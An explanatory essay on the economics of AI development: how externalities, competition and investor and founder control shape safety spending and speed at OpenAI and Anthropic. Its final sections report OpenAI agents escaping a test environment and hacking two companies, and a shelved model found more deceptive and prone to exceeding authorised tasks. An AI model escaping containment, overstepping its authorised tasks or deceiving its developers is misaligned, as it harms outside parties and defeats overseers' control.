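| Effect on others | What it leads to if nothing offsets it |
|---|---|
| Users and imitators keep most of the value | Too little development |
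| Rivals lose business to the developer | Too much spending, too early |
| Outsiders bear most of the risk of a disaster | Too much speed and too little safety work |
| Displaced workers lose income | Adoption that is too fast |
| Other people lose power to whoever controls the AI | Too much speed and too much concentration |

An employer's savings can offset a worker's lost wages, so those lost wages aren't automatically a loss to society. Suppose an employer replaces a clerk who earns $60,000 with an AI system that costs $50,000 to run. If the clerk finds another job at $55,000, the employer gains $10,000 and the clerk loses $5,000, so together they are $5,000 better off. If the clerk's best alternative pays $40,000, the clerk loses $20,000 and together they are $10,000 worse off. The employer makes the change in either case because it saves the same $10,000.

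How often the bad case occurs depends on how easily people can move to other work. In the volume that Agrawal and colleagues introduce, Manning and Aguirre count 7.2 million American workers who are highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt, mainly in clerical and administrative jobs. Many other exposed workers have good prospects of finding another job. In a later chapter of AI's development, Restrepo considers an economy in which AI can do nearly all work and labour's share of income approaches zero. Athey and Morton add that workers in countries that import AI could lose their jobs and then purchasing power as well, if a foreign monopolist charges high prices for the AI.

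Power is harder to put a price on. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, in the same volume, argue that AI could make central decision-making more efficient than markets, because it can collect and process knowledge once scattered among many people. Whoever controlled such a system would gain influence that others lost, and that loss would not appear in any company's accounts.

### The same project from two sides

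In the following example with invented numbers, a project has a 95 percent chance of success and a 5 percent chance of disaster. "Everyone" includes the developer.

| | Success | Disaster | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | +$2 trillion | −$1 trillion | +$1.85 trillion |
| Everyone, if the benefits are modest | +$10 trillion | −$500 trillion | −$15.5 trillion |
| Everyone, if the benefits are very large | +$600 trillion | −$500 trillion | +$545 trillion |

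The developer goes ahead whether the benefits to everyone are modest or very large, because its own calculation is the same in both cases. If the benefits are modest, the public would be better off without the project. If they are very large, the public would want the project even at a cost of many trillions of dollars, but the developer would abandon it if the bill rose by $2 trillion. The developer's result is bound to be far from the public's, because the developer receives a small part of the gain and bears 0.2 percent of the loss, but the public's result could be either better or worse.

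The effect on safety is easier to predict. Suppose extra safety work would cut the chance of disaster from 5 percent to 2.5 percent. That reduction is worth $75 billion to the developer, but it is worth $12.75 trillion to everyone if the benefits are modest and $27.5 trillion if they are very large. The developer therefore has too little reason to pay for safety, even when the project is well worth doing.

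### Whether customers already pay for safety

The risk of losing customers gives companies some reason to pay for safety, and *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how much. In its scenario, one company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider and the agencies can each pay for extra safety training.

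Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take business from the others. Suppose there are three agencies, their services are moderately close substitutes, and doubling the safety training halves the remaining accidents. By Tsoy's formulas, the agencies then do about 29 percent more safety training than would maximise their joint profit, but about 9 percent less than would be best if customers' gains from better and cheaper services counted too. With more than seven agencies, the amount of training would be above both levels. But each agency would earn less and train its chatbot less than with three, so more competition doesn't necessarily make the chatbots safer.

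The provider is more likely to do too little safety training, because the training helps every agency but the provider recovers only part of that value through the fees it negotiates. In one version of the model, a provider that can negotiate for half the gain does only a quarter of the safety training that would be most profitable for the whole supply chain. The agencies can make up the difference themselves, but at a higher total cost. Frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are in the provider's position when they sell access to their models.

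Tsoy's model covers frequent, fairly small errors and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. Its main version has only one provider, so it doesn't show how a race between developers affects safety.

Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against a rare disaster that would mostly hurt other people than for protection against everyday mistakes that hurt them. Suppose a bank loses $10 million a year through its chatbot's mistakes. It would pay up to $5 million a year for a model that made half as many. Now suppose the chatbot's model also has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs the world $500 trillion. The expected loss to the world is $50 billion a year. The bank is worth $10 billion, so even if the disaster would destroy it, the bank's expected loss is only $1 million a year. Switching to a safer model wouldn't prevent that loss if other customers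 kept using the dangerous one.

Customers also learn less from experience about disasters than about everyday mistakes. A bank can compare two chatbots' error rates within weeks, but a model with a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster each year will probably look as safe throughout its use as one with no such risk. Markets can still reduce the danger when safety work also makes a model more useful, but developers have less commercial reason to do safety work that customers never notice.

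### How much risk faster growth is worth

Dollar totals are a crude way to compare higher incomes with the end of humanity. If a disaster killed all 8 billion people and each life were valued at $10 million, a typical American figure, the loss would be $80,000 trillion. A 5 percent chance of that disaster would mean an expected loss of $4,000 trillion, far more than the benefits of even a $600 trillion project. But success might also save lives, and the $600 trillion may not include their value.

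The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, compares consumption and survival directly. In the simplest version of the model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g for as long as society uses it, but brings a yearly chance δ of human extinction. It is worth using as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g

v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, for someone who consumes c a year. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v is roughly 6. If AI brings growth of 10 percent a year and a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction, the expected loss is worth 6 percent of consumption, less than the 10 percent gain, so society should use it. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2 percent, the loss rises to 12 percent, more than the gain, and society should stop at once.

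Society should also stop eventually in the first case, because richer people have more to lose. How soon it should stop depends on γ, which also appeared in the interest rate equation and measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

If γ is 1, society should use the AI for 40 years and accept a 33 percent chance of extinction in return for 55 times as much consumption. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the total chance of extinction is 4 percent. Economists often use values above 1, but nobody can measure γ at the levels of wealth that advanced AI might bring.

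The results differ because money can buy only a limited amount of well-being when γ is above 1. With γ at 2, an average American in the model already has six-sevenths of the maximum. Someone whose consumption would otherwise never change should therefore accept at most a one-in-seven chance of death in return for unlimited wealth. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would provide half of that benefit anyway, after discounting, so the highest acceptable risk falls to about 7 percent.

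Jones then adds the possibility that AI extends people's lives. The table shows the highest one-time extinction risk that society should accept, with and without AI doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| | 10% growth, same lifespan | 10% growth, double lifespan | Unlimited consumption, same lifespan | Unlimited consumption, double lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ just above 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
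| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer lives matter so much because extra years of life, unlike extra consumption, don't lose value as people get more of them. In the model, people discount the future by 1 percent a year plus their yearly chance of dying. If that chance falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the total discount rate falls from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, which makes a steady stream of good years worth a third more. That gain alone would justify a 25 percent risk of losing everything.

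Giving more weight to the future can make society more or less cautious. In Jones's model, with γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, less discounting lowers the highest acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if lifespans stay the same, because more is at stake. If AI doubles lifespans, less discounting raises the highest acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because all later generations would live longer too.

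How much risk people should accept also depends on their income. According to Jones's formula with γ at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should accept a yearly risk of up to 4 percent in return for 10 percent growth, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept less than 0.8 percent. This assumes that both would share in the growth, but a poor worker who lost a job to AI might not.

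*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also finds that this measure of diminishing returns is decisive for how much risk society should tolerate. In one of its scenarios, the danger builds up as AI makes the economy grow. If the measure is above 1, society should tolerate very little risk, however fast the growth. If it is 1 or lower, society should tolerate much more risk, and more still when growth is faster.

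Jones made up the yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off. The model treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse because it also ends humanity's future. The table compares using AI now with never using it, but Jones acknowledges that waiting may be better if the risk is falling. Even if a 20 percent risk is acceptable according to the table, taking it could be a mistake if a few years' work would cut it to 5 percent.

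### Waiting to learn about damage that nobody can undo

Another reason to wait is to find out how dangerous a technology is. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study a technology that could raise productivity in many industries but might also cause serious harm through misuse. In their model, society learns about the danger over time and should usually adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

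The argument depends on damage being at least partly irreversible. Suppose AI would add $1 trillion of value in its first year of general use and has a 10 percent chance of causing harm, and a year of study would reveal whether it does. If the harm is permanent and costs $30 trillion, the expected loss from going ahead is $3 trillion, so society should give up the first year's gain and wait for the results. If society could stop the harm after a year at a total cost of $5 trillion, the expected loss would be $0.5 trillion, and society should go ahead. A company that had to pay for a tenth of the damage would go ahead in both cases.

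Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly if the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity. In the example with permanent harm, making AI twice as productive would double the first year's gain to $2 trillion and the expected loss to $6 trillion, so the net benefit of waiting would rise from $2 trillion to $4 trillion. Under these conditions, the exceptional productivity that supporters of fast adoption often cite strengthens the case for caution.

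Gans (2024) calls this a precautionary motive for delay. But waiting is useful only if people learn something in the meantime, and some harms may appear only when people use a technology. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can discover harms while they can still limit them. A trial with a few hundred volunteers works well for discovering that a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but less well for a danger that appears only once a system is very capable or that the trial itself could set off.

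### Whether speed increases the total danger

Jones's trade-off assumes that the world is safe if development stops. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) dispute this in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They distinguish state risk, which comes from technologies that already exist, from transition risk, which comes from developing new ones. Nuclear weapons are a state risk. There is some chance of nuclear war each year, and if that chance never falls, a war will eventually happen. *Securing posterity*, in Works in Progress, makes the same case without mathematics, arguing that stagnation is risky and growth leads to safety.

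The total state risk of a period is roughly the yearly hazard times the number of years it lasts. If technology advances twice as fast through a dangerous period, the world spends half as long in it. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the hazard is 0.1 percent a year today, rises for a while and then falls, which gives humanity about a 65 percent chance of surviving for the long term. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

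The hazard eventually falls because richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Long-term survival is possible in this model only if γ is above 1. Jones's model also supports caution when γ is above 1. In both models, this is because more consumption is worth little compared with staying alive once people are rich.

Speed has a less certain effect on transition risk. Suppose a stage of development takes ten years and has a hazard of 1 percent a year, for a total risk of about 10 percent. If society completes it in five years, the total falls to about 5 percent if the yearly hazard stays the same, is unchanged if the hazard doubles, and rises to about 20 percent if it quadruples. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's notation, the hazard is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ. Without any policy response, going faster reduces the total risk if ζ is below 1 and increases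 it if ζ is above 1. Good policy can make acceleration safer, because a government may respond to the greater danger with stricter precautions.

The models of AI racing in earlier sections give a reason to expect the hazard to rise steeply, because safety research in Gan's model, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, takes time that faster capability research doesn't shorten. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a similar example, in which protective tools improve at a fixed rate while dangerous technology accelerates. A large enough acceleration reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero. Their more optimistic results are about speeding up all technology together, whereas a race between AI companies mainly speeds up AI.

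Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that governments choose safety policy well, and they say their argument is no reason to leave risky technologies unregulated. In a later version of the paper (2025), they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. That is an argument against stopping all progress, but it doesn't show whether AI is currently moving too fast or too slowly.

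*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) compares the risk from AI with the other risks humanity would face during a delay. It assumes that delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by one year would reduce the risk from AI by about 1 percentage point. Over that year, natural disasters such as asteroids would add 0.0001 points of risk. Nuclear war, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending civilisation each century, would add about 0.001 points. Even Trammell and Aschenbrenner's much higher figure of 0.1 percent a year would add 0.1 points. On these figures delay makes humanity safer, but the 1-point benefit is an assumption. If safety researchers can make little progress until they have more advanced systems to study, the benefit could be close to zero.

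### The lives that delay would cost

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, later asked when developing superintelligence would be best for people alive now. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will die eventually and superintelligence might cure ageing and most diseases.

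If people now alive have 40 years left on average, and success with advanced AI would give them 1,400, then even a 97 percent chance of immediate death would leave them with an average of 42 years. That doesn't make the gamble sensible, since most people would not stake their remaining 40 years on a 3 percent chance of 1,400. Bostrom's later models allow for this by giving extra years less weight as a life gets longer. They also account for safety progress, discounting and a better quality of life. Even so, Bostrom finds that a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

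Whether to launch superintelligence and when to launch it are separate questions. A little over 60 million people die each year, about 0.75 percent of everyone alive. If superintelligence would save all of them, delaying it by a year would mean that those people die. Counting only the survival of people alive today, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

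Suppose the risk is 20 percent today and each year of safety research removes a tenth of what remains. The first year's delay is well worth it because it lowers the risk by 2 points. By this count, society should wait about ten years, until the risk is down to 7 percent. If a year's research removes only 3 percent of the remaining risk, the first year's delay lowers the risk by only 0.6 points, and society should launch immediately. The best launch date therefore depends at least as much on how fast the risk is falling as on how high it is.

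Bostrom often favours moving quickly to the required capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system. The best deployment date is earlier if the worst-off people get extra weight, since someone who is dying now can't wait for a safer system. But a developer in a race may be unable to pause before full deployment without losing its lead.

Bostrom acknowledges in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the analysis leaves out the goal of minimising extinction risk for its own sake. This omission matters because, if future generations count, the loss from extinction is far greater than 8 billion lives, while the loss from a year's delay stays roughly the same. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper expected people to cite it in support of acceleration despite its narrow assumptions. The reply was that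 concern for existing people can be one part of a broader moral view, and that it's worth knowing what that part implies.

### Where supporters and critics of speed part ways

People who think faster AI development is in the public interest have several arguments, none of which assumes that profit and the public interest are the same. Faster development may bring cures and higher incomes to people who need them soon. Developers keep so little of the value they create that they may be doing too little even now. Better technology might make existing dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics, easier to control. People discover some harms only by using AI. Some supporters add that a hostile country might otherwise get advanced AI first.

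One way to locate the disagreement is to ask how much a delay would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe to be worthwhile. The table compares the calculations above with Gan's figures for three developers.

| What the decision-maker counts | Smallest reduction in risk that justifies a delay |
|---|---|
| Humanity's survival, if nuclear war is the main other danger | 0.001 points a year |
| Humanity's survival, with the 0.1% yearly hazard in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example | 0.1 points a year |
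| The lives of people now alive | 0.75 points a year |
| The joint profit of three developers, in Gan's main scenario | 0.25 points a month |
| Each developer's own profit in a race, in the same scenario | 8.3 points a month |

If a year's delay would lower the risk by 2 percentage points, both someone who cares only about people alive now and someone who cares only about humanity's survival should support it. If it would lower the risk by 0.3 points, the first person should oppose it and the second should support it. Their disagreement is then about whose welfare counts, so better evidence about AI wouldn't settle it. Racing developers would refuse to wait in either case. Someone can therefore consistently believe that delay would lead to many deaths and that the race is still too fast.

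The biggest factual disagreement is over how dangerous AI is. Growiec (2026), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, lists published guesses at the chance that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. They run from about zero for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to nearly 100 percent for Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk. Altman, Amodei and Musk put it at 10 to 25 percent. Someone who agrees with LeCun has no reason to delay AI on these grounds, however much they value future generations. Even at 20 percent, the case for delay depends on how much of the risk it would remove, and few of these guesses come with an estimate of that.

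Values matter even when people agree on the odds of extinction. In Jones's table, with a 10 percent chance of extinction and γ at 2, using AI is not worth the risk if it only makes people richer, but it is if it also doubles their lifespan. People can disagree about the factual question of whether AI would do that, and about the question of values, which is whether longer lives for some justify risking everyone's.

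A participant in another discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points out that governments usually consider the welfare of a narrower group of people than Bostrom does. Voters give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and not much to living people in other countries. But the fact that societies decide this way doesn't mean they should. A government that counted only its own citizens would ignore most of the people its AI companies put at risk.

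Not all critics of accelerating AI base their objections on the interests of future generations. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries about being killed by AI before he turns 65. For someone with that worry, the hope that AI will help cure ageing is not a reason to build it faster.

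## How owners, investors and staff influence AI companies

Founders, directors, investors, suppliers and staff all affect what an AI developer does, although the models in the earlier sections treat each developer as a single decision-maker that wants profit. These people and firms stand to gain different amounts from moving quickly, and only some of them can stop a release.

### When money has changed a decision

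The clearest case of investor influence comes from the need for capital. OpenAI lost $38.5 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to Quartz (2026), so it depends on new investment. In spring 2025, the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not change its corporate structure by the end of the year. OpenAI made the change in October. It had other reasons to do so, but refusing could have cost it up to $20 billion, more than its revenue for the year.

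Anthropic has been under less immediate pressure. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its October 2026 prospectus, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

Supply contracts bind a company for longer. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing lists $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts all its compute commitments at about $800 billion, nearly 12 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic had to pay the $800 billion evenly over ten years, it would owe about $1.5 billion a week, whether or not it was training a new model. It could rent out idle chips or use them to serve customers, so a pause in training would waste only part of that. OpenAI paused some training in 2026 despite its own commitment of roughly $600 billion. The contracts make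 a long pause expensive, but there is little evidence that they have prevented one.

The evidence on revenue targets is also indirect. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Anthropic models and to the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When growth slows, a company whose valuation depends on its 2028 sales has an obvious reason to release a better model soon, but that doesn't show that its revenue target changed a release date.

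Share prices and valuations have probably affected when OpenAI will sell shares to the public. In June 2026, The Decoder relayed a New York Times report that OpenAI was leaning towards waiting until 2027, mainly because Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion and markets were weak. SoftBank's shares fell 13 percent in a day. Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* that Altman ruled out a 2026 sale in September, telling Fortune that it would come at an "ill-advised moment" given concerns about AI safety. The financial explanation predates the security breach that led OpenAI to pause training, so safety may have strengthened the case for waiting but is unlikely to be the whole reason.

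Altman has told staff that progress on self-improving AI could be a reason to remain private for a while, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*. A private company does not have to explain a bad quarter to public shareholders, but it still has to satisfy the investors it needs for its next funding round.

### What shares do to staff

AI companies pay many employees partly in shares, so those employees can gain a lot if the company's valuation rises. Someone with $5 million of OpenAI shares at the last private valuation of $730 billion would have about $6.8 million if the company reached Altman's target without issuing new shares.

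Pressure from staff and investors reversed the OpenAI board's decision to dismiss Altman. The board dismissed him on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, investors also applied pressure, and Altman was back four days after his dismissal. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

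When the board dismissed Altman, employees were waiting for a share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion, and many of them would have lost a lot of money if it fell through. But they may also have supported him out of loyalty or because they thought the board had behaved badly. An independent review later found that the dismissal followed a breakdown in trust, not a disagreement about safety. The episode shows that staff and investors could overrule the board, but it does not show that they did so for money.

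There is evidence that OpenAI used shares to discourage criticism. Until May 2024, its exit agreements let it cancel shares that departing employees had already earned if they refused to promise never to disparage the company. One departing employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists reported them, and said it had never cancelled anyone's shares. The threat could still have kept some former employees quiet, though nobody knows how many.

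### OpenAI's limit on investors' returns

OpenAI set up what it called a "capped-profit" company, which could take money from investors (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and staff could earn a limited return, and everything above the limit would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, so the limit on a $10 million investment would be $1 billion, as TechCrunch pointed out.

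Later OpenAI investors negotiated their own profit caps. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", according to the online forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*.

A cap affects only what investors gain from an enormous success. Suppose OpenAI's investors and staff could together receive at most $100 billion. The table compares that arrangement with one in which the nonprofit owns 26 percent of the shares, as it did after the 2025 restructuring.

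| Total to share out | Investors and staff, with the cap | Nonprofit, with the cap | Nonprofit, with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $50 billion | $0 | $13 billion |
| $200 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion | $52 billion |
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | $900 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $9.9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit does better with shares than under the cap if the total is below about $135 billion, but much worse if OpenAI is as successful as it hopes. Investors with ordinary shares gain from every extra dollar, while under the cap they have nothing to gain by turning $1 trillion into $10 trillion.

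The cap on investors' returns also makes money harder to raise. An investor who can earn at most seven times the original stake needs at least a one-in-seven chance of success to break even on average, before allowing for the time the money is tied up. With the same cap, a bet with a 5 percent chance of success would return an average of 35 cents on the dollar, however large the prize. A low cap therefore deters investors who are betting on a small chance of a very large profit, and by 2025 OpenAI needed a great deal of their money. It had already loosened its terms by then. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI's 100-times cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, doubling roughly every four years.

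In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares and turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. Altman had explained in May that the cap made sense when a single AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong competitors. But the cap would have mattered most if one company did come to dominate, because few investors would reach a high cap in a market with many competitors.

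### What can still stop OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company. It can appoint and remove every director, and it will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

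An internal group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman or another authorized member of management then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, unless the committee intervenes.

The committee has broad formal powers. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders can hardly judge how well OpenAI uses such powers because the organization is required to publish so little. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where she thinks it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, which gives him some distance from the company. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

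A scholar told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price, the company might ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement.

### What Anthropic's trust and founders can block

Anthropic limits its investors' votes but has never capped their returns. It is also a public benefit corporation, which protects its directors from investor lawsuits when they put AI safety ahead of shareholder value, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's governance. The law allows directors to make that choice but does not specify when they should.

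The October 2026 filing divides control as follows.

| | Can | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect and remove four of the seven directors | Manage the company, set its strategy or vote on general shareholder matters |
| The seven founders | Elect the other three directors and decide general shareholder votes, if most of them agree | Choose the trust's four directors |
| Public shareholders | Decide a general vote if the founders are split | Outvote founders who agree |
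| Employees | Settle a dispute over one of the trust's seats | Use their special shares in general votes |
| Amazon, Google and other partners | Hold shares and sell Anthropic computing power | Use their non-voting shares, except where the law requires a vote |

Anthropic's trust has places for five people with no financial interest in the company, and they choose their own successors. In October 2026 its four members included Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Anthropic's filing expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says, however, that the trust can stop company decisions. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous to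 release, they could advise against the release, or replace directors until the board blocked it, though replacing directors may take longer than releasing a model.

The trust can lose its majority on Anthropic's board when one of its four seats is vacant. This happened in October, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the chief executive breaks ties under the rules in force before the share sale.

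Filling the vacancy doesn't entirely solve this, because for one of the trust's four seats, the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice and put the decision to a staff vote. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. The founders choose three directors, so if staff sided with them in such a dispute, the trust's remaining three would no longer be a majority. That helps explain Mowshowitz's conclusion that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

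The founders' 50.1 percent of the votes comes from a single special share that gives them no right to profits. If the founders cannot reach a majority among themselves, the share's votes follow those of the public's shares. The share disappears once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. After that, directors serve staggered three-year terms, so shareholders could replace only some of them in any one year.

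Founder control of this kind is common. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The trust is more unusual. Its designers called it "a kind of modest experiment" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), and they gave a large majority of shareholders a check on the trustees. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot see how that check would work now.

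This structure protects the people who run Anthropic from impatient shareholders, but they still have a personal interest in profit. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, which would be worth roughly $21 billion at the expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. A 1 percent rise in the share price would add more than $200 million to each founder's stake. Amodei's pay for 2025 was nearly $18 million, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

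The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would leave them with about $4 billion each. The pledge weakens their financial motive but doesn't remove it, and people who plan to give money away may still want more of it to give. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and relying on the founders is the same kind of gamble.

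Even perfectly selfless directors would face competition from other companies, and limiting shareholders' votes does nothing to reduce that pressure.

### The case for a careful company at the front

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives a reason for Anthropic's founders to compete despite the danger, which is that a successful and responsible company can start a "Race to the Top". Other developers can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and its detailed risk reports help the public oversee the whole industry.

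Amodei puts particular weight on hiring. When new employees say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

The strategy works better for a company in the lead, because it has more influence over the others. But Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A rival that sees a better model has to respond with one of its own.

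An example with invented numbers shows how a careful AI company could reduce risk by being safer than its rivals, or increase it by speeding up the race. Three careless developers are equally likely to build a dangerous system first, and whichever does so has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If a careful company with a 20 percent chance replaces one of them, the average risk falls to 26.7 percent. If the other two then close half the gap with the careful company, their risk falls to 25 percent and the average to 23.3 percent. But if the careful company also makes everyone hurry, and this adds more than 6.7 percentage points to the average, the risk is higher than it would have been without the company.

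The argument thus depends on how much more careful the rivals become and how much faster they go, both of which are hard to measure. Amodei's account of the hiring effect is a chief executive's impression of his own strategy. At least one practice may be spreading. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and the White House accord that six companies signed in September supported similar steps across the industry. The government and a summer of security breaches may have done more to encourage those steps than Anthropic's example did.

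The strategy is also less likely to work when restraint would make a company lose its lead. A developer that copies a popular safety practice loses little speed and may win over staff and customers, but one that copies a slowdown falls behind any competitor that doesn't. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as showing that the company accepts this, since it will admit evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

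Some critics also doubt the motive. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that a costly race to build the biggest models may be a poor sales pitch. Amodei replies that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

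### OpenAI's pause and a model it shelved

OpenAI showed the most visible restraint of 2026. On 21 July it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. OpenAI later said it had paused some training of its most advanced models for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring. It held back some larger training runs until it had stricter security requirements, and restarted the main one on 28 August.

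In early August OpenAI also slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risk. OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, kept going. It maintained that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

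OpenAI released Astra in early September and limited its most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had not met OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

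These decisions delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, but they may have been good business. OpenAI's revenue was about $2 billion a month early in 2026. If a new model would raise that by a fifth, delaying it by a month would cost $400 million in sales. An accident that drove away a tenth of customers for a year would cost $2.4 billion, so the delay would be worth it if it had more than a one-in-six chance of preventing the accident. A model that goes beyond its instructions is also a poor product for a company that wants to sell agents to businesses.

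### Resignations and an outside review

Five days after Astra came out, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence that people might be unable to control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. In a post that Axios quoted, he wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence.

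By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. Digital Market Reports, a trade publication, reported that Robinson called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

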